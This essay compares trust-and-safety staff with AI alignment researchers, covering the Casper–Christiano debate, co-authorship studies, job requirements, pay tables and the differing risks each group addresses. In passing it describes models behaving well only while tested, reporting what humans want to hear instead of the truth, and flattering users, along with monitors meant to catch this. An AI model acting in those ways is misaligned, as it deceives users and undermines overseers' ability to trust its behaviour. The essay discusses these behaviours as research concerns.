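Some people in both professions think that trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers work on a single continuum, and that they are kept apart mostly by social factors, such as who trained with whom and who reports to whom, rather than by disagreement. The executive who couldn't place his company's AI safety team, for example, may not have disagreed with it. Most people who hold this view ask for cooperation, not a merger.

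### Casper's three reasons

Casper, who works mainly on interpretability, answered Christiano's post with one titled "Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications", which he called a reply rather than an objection. He used "near-term applications" to mean any hard problem involving AI and society, including self-driving cars, weapons and unemployment. Trust-and-safety staff would recognise only part of his list as their work, chiefly the misuse of text and image generators.

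Casper's first reason is that harms short of extinction matter in themselves, and that anyone who cares about health or animal welfare should care about them. A commenter agreed but replied that a problem can matter without being the best use of a researcher's time, and that politically charged problems are especially hard to assess. Casper largely accepted this, writing that if this were the only reason, near-term AI work would resemble many other worthy causes that probably aren't the most important. His case therefore depends on the other two reasons.

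The second argument is that near-term work produces tools and rules that people can reuse when the stakes are higher. Making self-driving cars safe requires ways to detect and handle unfamiliar situations. A good recommender system has to work out what people actually want rather than what they seem to want. Discriminatory systems and abused image generators require laws that define harm and give victims recourse. Casper thought the resulting bureaucracy might also slow the release of dangerous systems. Someone in trust and safety would want such a law to stop abuse and might see the delay as a drawback.

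The third reason is political. Casper thought that people worried about extinction had turned natural allies into opponents by dismissing their work. Several sympathetic outsiders had told him they felt dismissed and were hesitant to get involved. He called it "overwhelmingly clear" that this failure to engage was a bigger source of backlash than the inoffensive chatbots that worried Christiano. His evidence was his own conversations and a general impression of the press, which is thin support for such a confident claim.

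Casper also saw virtually no downside to being more popular. A commenter objected that the people building AI regard most near-term safety people as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", so researchers who want to influence the builders should keep a visible distance from that group. This objection looks stronger now than it did in 2022 because of the later political attacks on trust and safety.

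### Christiano's answer

Christiano replied that he agreed with what he took to be the most important claims. He thought that some near-term uses of alignment might well be top priorities and that people working on them were worth helping and befriending. But he wanted to stay clear about what he and the Alignment Research Center cared about, because clear goals make for better research and he might otherwise mislead people about his priorities.

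Christiano gave the example of mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks inside a model for signs that it produced an answer abnormally. He was mainly concerned that a model might learn to report what a human would say instead of what is true, or might recognise a test and behave well only until it ended. Neither problem is likely to be serious in a car, because engineers can check what happened on the road. A reviewer who assumed the research was meant to prevent car crashes would find many of his technical choices bizarre, and Christiano thought that trying to satisfy such a reviewer would push the work in an unhealthy direction. Other readers might like the research for reasons he would feel dishonest encouraging.

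Casper doubted that the tools would differ so much. He argued that any misaligned model does bad things on some set of inputs, so a good method for finding hidden misalignment should find ordinary faults too. Another commenter offered the counterexample of a tool that detects whether a model is telling the truth as it knows it. Such a tool wouldn't help with an unsafe car, because the car isn't concealing an ability to drive safely. Casper answered that the technique behind the tool could detect other things as well. They eventually agreed that research that improves a general technique helps many applications, while research that refines it for one purpose may help only that one.

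By that distinction, the two fields' work overlaps more on some projects than on others. Christiano accepted that adversarial testing, in which researchers try to make a model fail, could plausibly serve both present reliability and future safety, but he did not accept this for his own theoretical research. An alignment team that mostly does adversarial testing therefore has more to share with trust and safety than one that mostly does theoretical research.

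Whether the two belong together also depends on how AI develops. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a company statement from March 2025, contrasts two views. In the first, dangerous AI arrives in a sudden jump, and people can only practise for that moment. In the second, AI improves gradually, so people make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and the abuse reported today becomes useful evidence. OpenAI says it has moved from the first view to the second. It lists misuse, misalignment and social disruption together, and says the risks in each range from present to speculative.

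A company that earns money by releasing models has an interest in believing that releases improve safety. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused OpenAI of rewriting its history in the statement. He thought the statement subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, so Christiano's worry may still apply.

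### Alignment as integrity work

The Integrity Institute is an organisation for people who do "integrity work", a term that overlaps heavily with trust and safety. In 2023 its podcast interviewed Willner, who was still at OpenAI, and Todor Markov, a researcher there. Sahar Massachi, the institute's co-founder, sat in as a guest host and described the conversation in Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*

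Massachi immediately recognised the two guests as integrity workers. They weighed trade-offs, checked quality and planned for users who would try to get around them. They thought about how to make a system that nobody fully understands seem friendly, but they also had to stop the image generator DALL-E from drawing penises on the day it launched. Massachi wrote that alignment "is also integrity work" because it is about structure, trade-offs and incentives.

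The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is much less so, because neither guest was there as an alignment researcher and "structure, trade-offs and incentives" is broad enough to describe running a hospital. Markov's job is better evidence of continuity between the two fields. According to the podcast's page, Integrity Institute's *GPT4*, he was a deep-learning researcher with a master's degree in statistics, and he built content moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4. So at least one person at OpenAI was doing a researcher's work on a trust-and-safety problem.

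On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), a host asked David Sullivan, who runs an industry group called the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, what he would advise OpenAI's chief executive to do. Sullivan described three groups inside AI companies, which work on catastrophic risk, responsible AI, and trust and safety, each with its own training and bosses. "I don't think that these teams are talking to each other," he said, and he recommended removing the barriers between them. This was an outsider's impression, and he gave no examples.

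Ravi Iyer, a former Meta data scientist on the same programme, described a problem that might not fit wholly within either team's work. A friend had asked a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas, and it told him his question was great. Iyer attributed this flattery partly to training on answers people say they prefer, and partly to companies' wish to keep people using the product. An alignment researcher could work on the first cause, while the second is a business decision that a trust-and-safety review might catch. If each team deals only with its own part, the flattery may well continue.

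Even these two disagreed about where the work should happen. Sullivan thought talk about models was a distraction and companies should concentrate on making their products safe. Iyer replied that changes made earlier, in the model, are more robust, since people can often recover abilities that later training was supposed to remove. Vykhrest, who moved from trust and safety to a fellowship at the French Center for AI Safety, is more cautious about how much the fields share. She calls their problems "adjacent" and accepts that alignment and interpretability raise new technical difficulties.

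### How social is the divide?

The best measurements come from academic research, and they compare AI safety with AI ethics, which is only a rough stand-in for trust and safety. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences. They found the papers using keyword lists and a language model, and labelled authors by the keywords in their papers. In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors came from the same side. With groups of roughly these sizes, random pairing would give about 50%. The literature was somewhat less divided than its authors, at 71.2%, because a few people had written with both sides. Roytburg and Miller concluded that the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual".

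Roytburg and Miller's figures show a social divide, but not its cause. Two people may not write together because they have never met, or because they disagree about what is worth studying. Only 9.5% of the papers used keywords from both lists, which suggests that the subject matter differs too. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both lists. The percentages for each side add up to 83.1% only if Roytburg and Miller left these mixed authors out or assigned each to one side, so the gap between people may be narrower than the headline figure suggests.

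Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the safety side became so closed. Researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often share funders, offices, friends and partners, and many publish on their own forums instead of at conferences. When David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked some of them why, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Language researchers outside the group complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Casper hoped to prevent this kind of waste, although in this case the people being overlooked were other academics.

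### Bridging problems

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) also compares AI ethics with AI safety and distinguishes four ways of handling the tension between them.

Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. It can expose hidden assumptions, but it often turns into personal attacks and drives newcomers away. Disengagement means refusing to discuss the disagreement, perhaps by saying everyone should get on with the technical work. This avoids conflict but leaves each side's caricatures of the other uncorrected. In compartmentalized coexistence, the groups share a venue or a project, but one takes fairness and the other alignment, and nobody examines how their work interacts. Critical bridging, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer, means stating the disagreements openly while looking for specific things to do together.

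Sullivan's account of AI companies sounds like the third. Putting both teams in one department might change very little if they still presented their work separately at a shared weekly meeting.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh study bridging only in the sense of identifying shared problems, though it can also mean connecting communities or reconciling worldviews. They collected 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier survey, research organisations and individual researchers. They used software to find common terms and topics, and from these drew up lists of 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks. One of them then read every title and abstract and assigned up to three risks to each paper, first from its own field's list and then from both lists together. They counted it as a sign of overlap when an ethics paper received a risk from the safety list, or the reverse.

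Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven concerns shared by AI safety and AI ethics research, including models that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Malicious use is the closest to trust and safety, but ethics researchers covered it only briefly, mostly from 2024 onward. The abstracts of safety papers have also become more like those of ethics papers, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

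Work labelled interpretability can have different aims. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations that help people hold a system to account after it has failed, while safety researchers want to understand a model well enough to prevent the failure. A tool built for one purpose may be useless for the other, as Christiano said of anomaly detection and cars. The study used a single annotator working from abstracts, so it cannot show how often this happens.

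Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend structured debates, joint attempts to break models, and evaluations and standards that both sides design. The proposals are sensible, but the study doesn't test them. It maps what people write about and doesn't compare how groups fared under the four approaches.

### Shared problems and shared teams

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also do not claim that shared problems call for shared teams. They leave out communities and institutions because studying them would take sociological and anthropological research, and they list the design of joint institutions as an open question.

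Two groups can share a problem and still need separate managers. A company's accountants and auditors examine the same books, and the auditors are useful partly because they don't answer to the head of accounting. Similarly, if alignment researchers are supposed to check whether a safeguard works, they may do it better when they don't report to the person who built it.

Budgets raise a similar difficulty. Suppose both groups want a classifier that detects manipulative replies. Trust-and-safety staff need it running on live conversations within a month, with few enough false alarms for reviewers to handle. Alignment researchers want to spend a year finding out whether a model could learn to evade it. The two groups can share data and code, but a shared budget would bring back the problem of dilution.

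Most of what Casper and Sullivan want is possible without a merger. Researchers can learn from present systems by reading the investigators' reports, and alliances don't require a common manager. Problems like flattery are harder because each team may assume they belong to the other. A company could make one person responsible for such a problem and let them use some of both teams' time. A joint department is another solution, but the case for it depends on how well joint departments work in practice, and a map of research topics isn't evidence of that.

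### What the three views disagree about

Some of the disagreement concerns values, such as how much a small chance of extinction should count against fraud that is certain to happen. Much of the rest turns on five questions of fact:

1. How large is the social gap inside companies? If the groups differ greatly in background, pay and prestige, a joint team may begin with one of them on top. People who see one field expect much of the distance to disappear once the two work together.
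2. Are the groups guarding against different dangers? The case for keeping alignment research apart is strongest if a takeover by AI would look nothing like today's failures. The case for one field is strongest if today's failures are early versions of it.
3. Do the same skills serve both kinds of work? Markov's job suggests that some do, but one engineer who builds moderation tools says little about investigators or theorists.
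4. What happens when companies merge or split the teams? Some alignment researchers expect research to suffer from a merger, and some trust-and-safety staff expect enforcement to suffer. Both could happen in the same company.
5. Who is heard when either group objects to a launch? A single head of safety might carry more weight with executives than two rivals would, or might settle the disagreement privately before any executive learns of it.

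## How the groups differ in background, hiring, pay and prestige

Job advertisements are the best public evidence on how AI companies treat the two groups. California requires employers to publish pay ranges, and many of the jobs are in San Francisco, so anyone can compare similar jobs at the same company. The advertisements don't show who was hired or what pay they negotiated, but they do contradict part of the common view that alignment researchers have doctorates and study future risks, while trust-and-safety staff are former moderators who deal with current harms.

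### What applicants need

Applicants for OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*, a San Francisco post, should have a PhD or equivalent research experience and strong skills in building large machine-learning systems. Anthropic asks for less, as does Google for its research engineers. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and some history of contributing to AI experiments. Anthropic treats published papers as a bonus and holds every interview in the programming language Python. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent and three years in software or machine learning. Google's more senior *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) requires a PhD or equivalent experience, six years in the field and at least one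 scientific publication.

Trust-and-safety staff face much the same formal requirements as alignment researchers. Anthropic requires the same minimum education for its *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) as for its alignment job. Google requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent for its *Principal Analyst, Trust and Safety Trusted Experiences, GenAI* (2026) but prefers a master's or doctorate. It doesn't mention that preference for its alignment engineers.

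The groups differ more in the experience they need. OpenAI wants at least eight years of relevant work for its *Program Manager, Critical Harm Operations* and *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations* roles. Its *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* needs at least five years in fields such as content moderation, investigations or fraud. Anthropic's child safety analyst must have worked on child safety enforcement, must have coordinated a review operation, and must be able to query a database. Anthropic prefers candidates who have also reported cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Few people could learn all this without working for a large online platform or a child protection body.

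Alignment teams seem more willing to hire from neighbouring fields. In an advertisement for researchers on AI agent safety, OpenAI tells applicants that they need no prior safety or alignment experience and welcomes people who have only recently decided that the subject matters. A good machine-learning engineer can therefore move into alignment research, but even a strong alignment researcher would struggle to qualify for the child safety job.

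None of these advertisements names preferred previous employers, so evidence on where people come from is mostly biographical. Navaroli (2025), in *Through to Thriving*, interviewed two people with more than two decades in trust and safety between them. Jerrel Peterson, director of content policy at Spotify, trained as a social worker and had hoped to become a legislator. Alice Hunsberger, who heads trust and safety at the moderation company Musubi, had edited documentary films. The field also recruited from elite universities early on. Willner recalls that the dozen people who sorted child abuse images with him at Facebook were full-time employees from universities such as Stanford and Harvard. These are a few recollections, and nobody appears to have counted the degrees or former employers of either group inside an AI company.

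The alignment side used to recruit largely through its own channels. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues argue that overlapping communities interested in existential risk and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) had merged into a single AI safety community. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions held it together. Someone who entered the field this way might hear the same ideas in a forum, from a careers adviser and later from colleagues, which would help explain why alignment researchers agreed so readily about which dangers mattered.

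The study describes past hiring better than present hiring, since OpenAI now advertises to people with no background in the subject. The old channels also advertise jobs other than research. For example, the Effective Altruism job board has listed an Anthropic enforcement post, dealing with violence and extremism, under "AI safety & policy". It is not known whether anyone got the job that way, but readers of the board could see enforcement and research presented as parts of the same cause.

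### Night shifts and disturbing material

Working conditions differ more sharply than degrees do. OpenAI's global safety response analysts cover urgent cases around the clock, on rotating shifts that include weekends and holidays. OpenAI warns them that they may see sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing material. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) investigates influence operations, election manipulation and surveillance, and may have to work weekends and holidays around major elections. Google's *Principal Analyst, Generative AI* also has on-call duties. Anthropic gives the bluntest warning, telling child safety analysts that they will regularly see explicit sexual content involving minors and asking candidates to think carefully about this before they apply.

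The alignment job advertisements from the same three companies mention neither on-call work nor disturbing content. Alignment researchers may still see such content, since Anthropic's researchers test attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and some of those attempts presumably produce it. But a researcher can usually choose the examples and stop for the day, whereas a trust-and-safety analyst has to open whatever users have sent.

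OpenAI and Anthropic are more open with applicants than most employers about the content staff may see. A researcher who analysed more than 300 trust-and-safety job postings found a warning about content in only 14. Most of the 14 listed it among the duties or qualifications, where an applicant could mistake it for another required skill. The same researcher concluded that employers' decisions, such as better pay and limits on reviewing hours, matter greatly to workers' wellbeing. Personal coping strategies don't give workers control over the material they have to review.

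### Pay

The table compares the midpoints of the advertised pay bands. At OpenAI, for example, the midpoint is $397,500 for the alignment researcher and $266,000 for the critical harm program manager. The ratio is 1.49, meaning the researcher's midpoint is 49% higher.

| Company | Research job | Trust-and-safety job | Midpoints | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment researcher, $295,000–$500,000 | Critical harm program manager, $252,000–$280,000 | $397,500 and $266,000 | 1.49 |
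| OpenAI | Alignment researcher, $295,000–$500,000 | Senior operations analyst, $252,000–$335,000 | $397,500 and $293,500 | 1.35 |
| Anthropic | Alignment scientist, $350,000–$500,000 | Child safety analyst, $245,000–$285,000 | $425,000 and $265,000 | 1.60 |
| Anthropic | Alignment scientist, $350,000–$500,000 | Integrity analyst, $285,000–$330,000 | $425,000 and $307,500 | 1.38 |
| Google | Alignment engineer, $174,000–$253,000 | Principal analyst, $171,000–$248,000 | $213,500 and $209,500 | 1.02 |
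| Google | Senior staff safety scientist, $262,000–$365,000 | Principal analyst, $171,000–$248,000 | $313,500 and $209,500 | 1.50 |

The paired jobs are at the same company and in roughly the same place, though Anthropic's analysts can work in New York or Washington as well as San Francisco. They match only loosely on seniority. OpenAI gives no number of years for its alignment researcher, and Anthropic says only that the experience required depends on the internal level of the job. At Google, the pay gap depends heavily on seniority. Its alignment engineer and its principal analyst earn almost the same, but the engineer needs three years' experience and the analyst needs ten. A more senior alignment scientist earns 50% more than the analyst.

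Anthropic's ratios are also uncertain, because copies of its alignment advertisement list different pay. One copy on Anthropic's website lists $315,000 to $340,000, well below the band in the table. A job board's copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), dated the end of June, lists only $350,000, perhaps because the job board kept only the bottom of the range. If $350,000 was the real salary, the ratio to the child safety analyst's pay falls from 1.60 to 1.32, and the ratio to the integrity analyst's pay from 1.38 to 1.14.

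Pay for enforcement work appears to have risen. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Safeguards Policy Analyst* (2025) offered $170,000 to $200,000 for building and running enforcement workflows. The 2026 integrity analyst job involves similar work, and the midpoint of its salary range is 66% higher, although it may be a more senior job.

At OpenAI, most of the pay gap between the two groups is at the top of the salary bands. An alignment researcher hired at the bottom of the band would earn $295,000, almost exactly the midpoint for a senior operations analyst. But the researcher's band extends to $500,000, compared with $335,000 for the senior analyst. The program manager's band is only $28,000 wide, which leaves little room to pay an exceptional manager more.

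These figures leave out a large part of what people earn. All three companies add equity, and OpenAI also offers bonuses to eligible employees, but none publishes the size of its share grants. Google's alignment engineer role has a bonus target of 15%, which would raise the midpoint from $213,500 to about $245,500 before any shares. If researchers get larger grants than analysts, the table understates the pay gap, possibly by a lot. The table also doesn't adjust for night shifts or for the years people with doctorates spent on a student's income.

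### Why researchers earn more

OpenAI's other advertisements suggest that alignment researchers may earn more because they do research, rather than because executives worry more about extinction than about fraud. OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* earns $380,000 for studying the effects of AI on society, including what happens when people treat chatbots as human, a subject closer to present harms than to an AI takeover. A specialist hired as *Model Policy Manager* earns $207,000 to $295,000 for writing rules on how models should handle chemical and biological risks, which OpenAI classes as potentially catastrophic. The researcher earns about 1.5 times the midpoint of the policy specialist's range, despite working on less deadly risks.

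Pay therefore seems to depend more on a person's occupation than on the kind of danger they address. People who can train and test large models could take jobs building products instead, so a company has to match what product teams would pay. Investigators have fewer alternatives of this kind. Comparing the pay of software engineers in the two departments would test this better, because the engineers could do each other's jobs.

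Advertised pay for policy writers also varies. An investor's job board listed OpenAI's *Product Policy Manager* at $345,000, well inside the range for alignment researchers. OpenAI's *Product Policy* advertisement for a child safety policy manager offered $261,000 to $290,000. A joint department would have large pay differences within trust and safety as well as between trust and safety and research.

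If the market for skills causes most of the pay gap, merging the groups wouldn't remove it. The gap would be easier to notice, since an investigator and a researcher might sit in the same meeting and report to the same manager. In its job advertisements, OpenAI also offers little extra pay for connecting the groups. Its *Program Manager, Safety* coordinates safety reviews before launches, and must know content moderation, be able to work with research teams and care about the safety of artificial general intelligence. The job pays $162,000 to $240,000, and the midpoint is about the same as for the analyst who works nights.

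### Two career ladders

In trust and safety, the lowest job is reviewing content, often for an outside contractor. A reviewer may then become an analyst at a technology company, handling escalated cases and suggesting changes to the rules. OpenAI advertises jobs at this stage for people with five or more years' experience. After about eight years, a senior analyst takes on less well-defined problems and coaches junior staff, while others move into program management or policy. Above them are leads, and above the leads is the head of trust and safety. For a lead on user wellbeing, Anthropic requires experience managing teams and direct exposure to abuse cases. Willner, for example, started in Facebook's original team of moderators, wrote its earliest content policies and built the teams that enforced them. He then ran community policy at Airbnb before OpenAI made him head of trust and safety.

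A career in alignment research usually starts with a doctorate or a training fellowship such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers for a few months of supervised work. People at this stage try to produce a paper, or at least an experiment that a hiring manager can read. Those hired by a company start as research engineers or scientists, running experiments on other people's questions and gradually proposing more of their own. Senior scientists choose a line of research, and some go on to lead teams. Christiano reached that point through a doctorate and a job at OpenAI.

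Researchers start on much higher pay than trust-and-safety staff. OpenAI's *Research Scientist, PhD* (2026), a general research post that seems intended for people with recent doctorates, offers $250,000 to $380,000. Its minimum is only $2,000 below that for the critical harm program manager, who needs eight years' experience. The scientist may be no younger, because a doctorate can take five years or more. But a researcher can reach this pay in a first industry job, while a trust-and-safety worker may take most of a decade to reach it.

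People can move between the two career tracks, and a few have. The requirements in job advertisements make this easier for mid-level staff than for those at the bottom or top. Outsourced reviewers have no obvious way to learn research skills at work, and research leads would have to take a pay cut to move into trust and safety, which they have no obvious reason to do.

### The reviewers below staff

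The people who read the most disturbing material often work for contractors rather than the technology company. Willner compares outsourced moderation to piecework in the early textile industry, when people knitted garments at home to a manufacturer's specification. Reviewers make thousands of decisions in a shift of eight to twelve hours, following a document that someone else wrote. He says companies treat this as entry-level work and pay badly for it.

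Reviewing content is hard for reasons besides trauma, according to Willner. Much of what reviewers see is dull and breaks no rules, so they lose concentration. They also have to apply a company's moral judgements instead of their own, often on subjects they feel strongly about. People with better options leave. As an example of the high turnover in such jobs, Willner put average retention in Airbnb's outsourced trust-and-safety teams at about nine months. He gave the figure in a talk, without data, and Airbnb's reviewers may have had easier work than those at a large social network.

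Nine months is far short of the five years of experience that OpenAI wants in an analyst. If reviewers left at a steady rate and stayed nine months on average, only about one in 800 would still be there after five years. Some would continue their careers at other companies, so the true chance of promotion must be higher. But reviewing, the lowest-level trust-and-safety job, doesn't reliably lead to a job at the next level.

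High turnover harms the work as well as the workers. Willner says companies must keep training newcomers and retraining them whenever the rules change, and expertise never has time to build up. He also thinks a policy for reviewers can be only about five or six pages long, because nobody can apply a hundred-page document to a thousand decisions a day.

AI companies appear to have kept this arrangement. Anthropic's child safety analyst is the main contact for "review partners", and recruits them into the process, trains them and checks them. Anthropic prefers candidates who have designed support for reviewers of harmful material. OpenAI also expects its senior trust-and-safety staff to work with vendors. Neither company's job advertisements list the partners' pay or turnover. Including the partners in the table would lower the average pay for trust-and-safety work, perhaps by a lot.

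Alignment research relies on similar labour, though less visibly. Human raters choose between answers to train models through RLHF, and Willner points out that this is also classification, with the same problems of consistency. A full comparison of pay would have to include these raters as well as trust-and-safety reviewers.

### Papers and confidential cases

Alignment researchers can put their names on much of their work. The duties in Anthropic's advertisement include contributing ideas, figures and writing to papers, blog posts and talks. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* studies whether people can spot misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and is expected to produce publishable research when the results advance the science. In its advertisement for *Researcher, Alignment Science*, OpenAI describes the team's work as half producing publishable results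 and half improving the company's own models.

Trust-and-safety staff also write a lot, but mostly for colleagues. OpenAI's program manager keeps decision logs and lists of risks, and Anthropic's child safety analyst maintains decision trees and review guidelines. The material is often secret. OpenAI warned applicants for its *Critical Harm Operations Analyst* role that they might handle highly confidential content. Publishing the details of a case could also expose a victim.

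This affects careers even if nobody looks down on casework. Suppose an alignment researcher and an investigator each apply for a new job after three good years. The researcher can link to four papers, and the new employer can ask outsiders about them. The investigator can say that she closed difficult cases and hope that a former manager will confirm it. Google requires a publication for its senior safety post, which would exclude her however good she was. A joint department could avoid this problem in its promotions by having senior investigators assess casework in confidence, much as researchers review each other's drafts.

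Claims about prestige rest mostly on anecdote. Peterson told Navaroli that trust and safety is "thankless work" and that people don't know its practitioners exist. Hunsberger remembered strangers being amazed, 15 or 20 years ago, that anyone looked at accounts to decide whether users were breaking rules, and she finds it just as exhausting now to explain why the job should exist. The former moderators complained that companies treated their work like catering. None of these people was comparing trust and safety with alignment research, and the moderators had worked for social networks.

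Department labels are another weak clue. OpenAI listed the critical harm analyst's job under "Go To Market", a term for sales and marketing staff, and the team belonged to its Support organisation. OpenAI may have seen the work as a kind of customer service, but the label could also be an accident of how the company sorted its vacancies, since other advertisements for similar jobs appear under "Trust & Safety".

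OpenAI and Anthropic advertise higher base pay for alignment research than for most enforcement work, and they make publication part of a researcher's job. Neither fact shows how much colleagues respect each other, but a survey could measure this by asking staff whose objections they take most seriously or which jobs they would want.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller found that over 83% of academic collaborations stay within AI safety or within AI ethics, but this figure depends on how they labelled the papers they studied, which date from 2020 to 2025.

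They searched 102,329 conference papers using two hand-compiled lists, one of 114 safety terms and one of 102 ethics terms. In a test on 225 papers, the lists caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also let in many papers about neither. To remove these, they had a language model read each candidate's title and abstract and reject papers whose main topic was something else, which cut 11,831 papers to the final 6,442. Each paper's score is the number of safety terms it matches divided by the total number of terms it matches from both lists, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. A paper counts as purely safety only if it scores exactly 1, purely ethics only if it scores 0, and mixed otherwise. Authors are scored from their papers in the same way, so one ethics paper alongside nine safety papers makes someone a mixed author.

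To find the people who connect the two sides, Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, accounted for 58.0% of these chains. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within one community from 83.1% to 90.7%.

Most of the 58.0% has nothing to do with the division between the two camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the top 1% still accounted for 52.9%. In most fields a few prolific people have written with many others, so chains of co-authorship between any two groups tend to run through them. The difference of about five percentage points is statistically significant, but it is much weaker evidence of a fragile link between the camps than the 58.0% appears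 to be.

Their measure of distance gives better evidence of separation. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But the figure for pairs of ethics authors was even lower, at 15.0%, while for pairs of safety authors it was 23.6%. This suggests that the safety researchers form a fairly tight network, while the ethics researchers are too scattered to count as a second closed community.

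Trust and safety barely appears in Roytburg and Miller's data, because most of its practitioners don't publish at conferences. Its subjects are also split between the two keyword lists. "Content moderation", "hate speech" and "misinformation" count as ethics, while "jailbreaking", "safety filters" and "AI misuse" count as safety. An engineer at an AI company who wrote one paper on detecting hate speech and another on blocking jailbreaks could therefore be counted as one of the few people linking the two communities, even though she wrote both as part of the same job. The code and filtered data are public, so someone could give trust and safety its own keyword list and see whether its authors write with ethics or safety researchers.

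## Whether the two groups are guarding against different dangers

Trust-and-safety staff mostly guard against misuse, while alignment researchers guard against misalignment. Anthropic used the same distinction to set the scope of its *2025 pilot risk report*. The company argued there that its models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It left out dangers that depend mainly on people's harmful intentions, as well as milder kinds of misalignment, such as flattering users.

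| | Trust and safety | Alignment research on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | A user, or nobody in particular when the user is in distress | The model |
| Unit of harm | A case, usually with a few victims | One event that nobody can undo |
| Evidence | User reports, flagged conversations, counts of bans and referrals | Experiments on models, and arguments about what the results imply |
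| Tolerance for error | Some, since staff can correct many mistakes | Almost none for the event itself, plenty in the experiments |
| Feedback | Hours to months | Months for an experiment, perhaps never for the danger |

Trust-and-safety staff don't always have an adversary. Some users are suicidal, and a ban would hardly help them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that the company's reviewers can ban someone who seems to be planning violence, but that for users who express suicidal intent the company relies on the model, which it has trained to direct them to a crisis line.

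Counts of cases are also hard to interpret. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). A high number could mean that more users were planning violence, that the classifiers had improved, or that reviewers had become quicker to call the police after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months before that shooting without reporting it. Counts also leave out the cases that detectors miss. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, but the parents' accounts received no alerts.

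Alignment researchers can't measure the danger of an AI takeover by counting past cases, because there haven't been any. Anthropic's risk report instead presents an argument supported by tests, including those run by an automated auditor and an evaluation by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation.

Trust-and-safety staff have to accept a fair amount of error. OpenAI explains in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it must tolerate false alarms to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations. Even the clinicians who rated the model's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other just 71% to 77% of the time. Willner recalled a worse result from Facebook, where a dozen employees with a year in the job sorted child abuse material independently and agreed on only about 40% of it. A moderation system can work tolerably at such rates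 because a second reviewer can overturn a wrongful ban, whereas no reviewer could reverse a takeover by AI.

Fast feedback also depends on having enough people to read the messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. Such a group still eventually learns about many of its failures from a relative, a journalist or the police, whereas researchers who wrongly conclude that a model is safe may get no warning until their mistake has serious consequences.

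### A calculation with two unknowns

If both groups save lives, one could compare them by counting the people at risk. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use it in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. If the share is still the same, the 1.2 billion weekly users that the company reported in September 2026 would include 1.8 million such people a week (0.0015 × 1.2 billion).

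These people are at risk, but most will not die by suicide. Many were probably suicidal before they opened the chatbot, and some may have found it helpful. Suppose that better answers and faster human help would prevent one death a year for every 2,000 people in the weekly figure. That would save 900 lives a year, though the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower.

If AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, and about 8 billion people are alive, the expected number of deaths is 800,000 a year. That figure assumes nobody does anything about the risk, whereas the 900 is the number of lives that the work would save. A fair comparison needs the share of the 800,000 deaths that alignment research would prevent. The table shows two guesses.

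| Assumed yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year | Lives saved if research cuts the chance by 1% | Lives saved if research cuts it by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000,000 | 80,000 | 800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 8,000 | 80 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 80 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 8 | Fewer than 1 |

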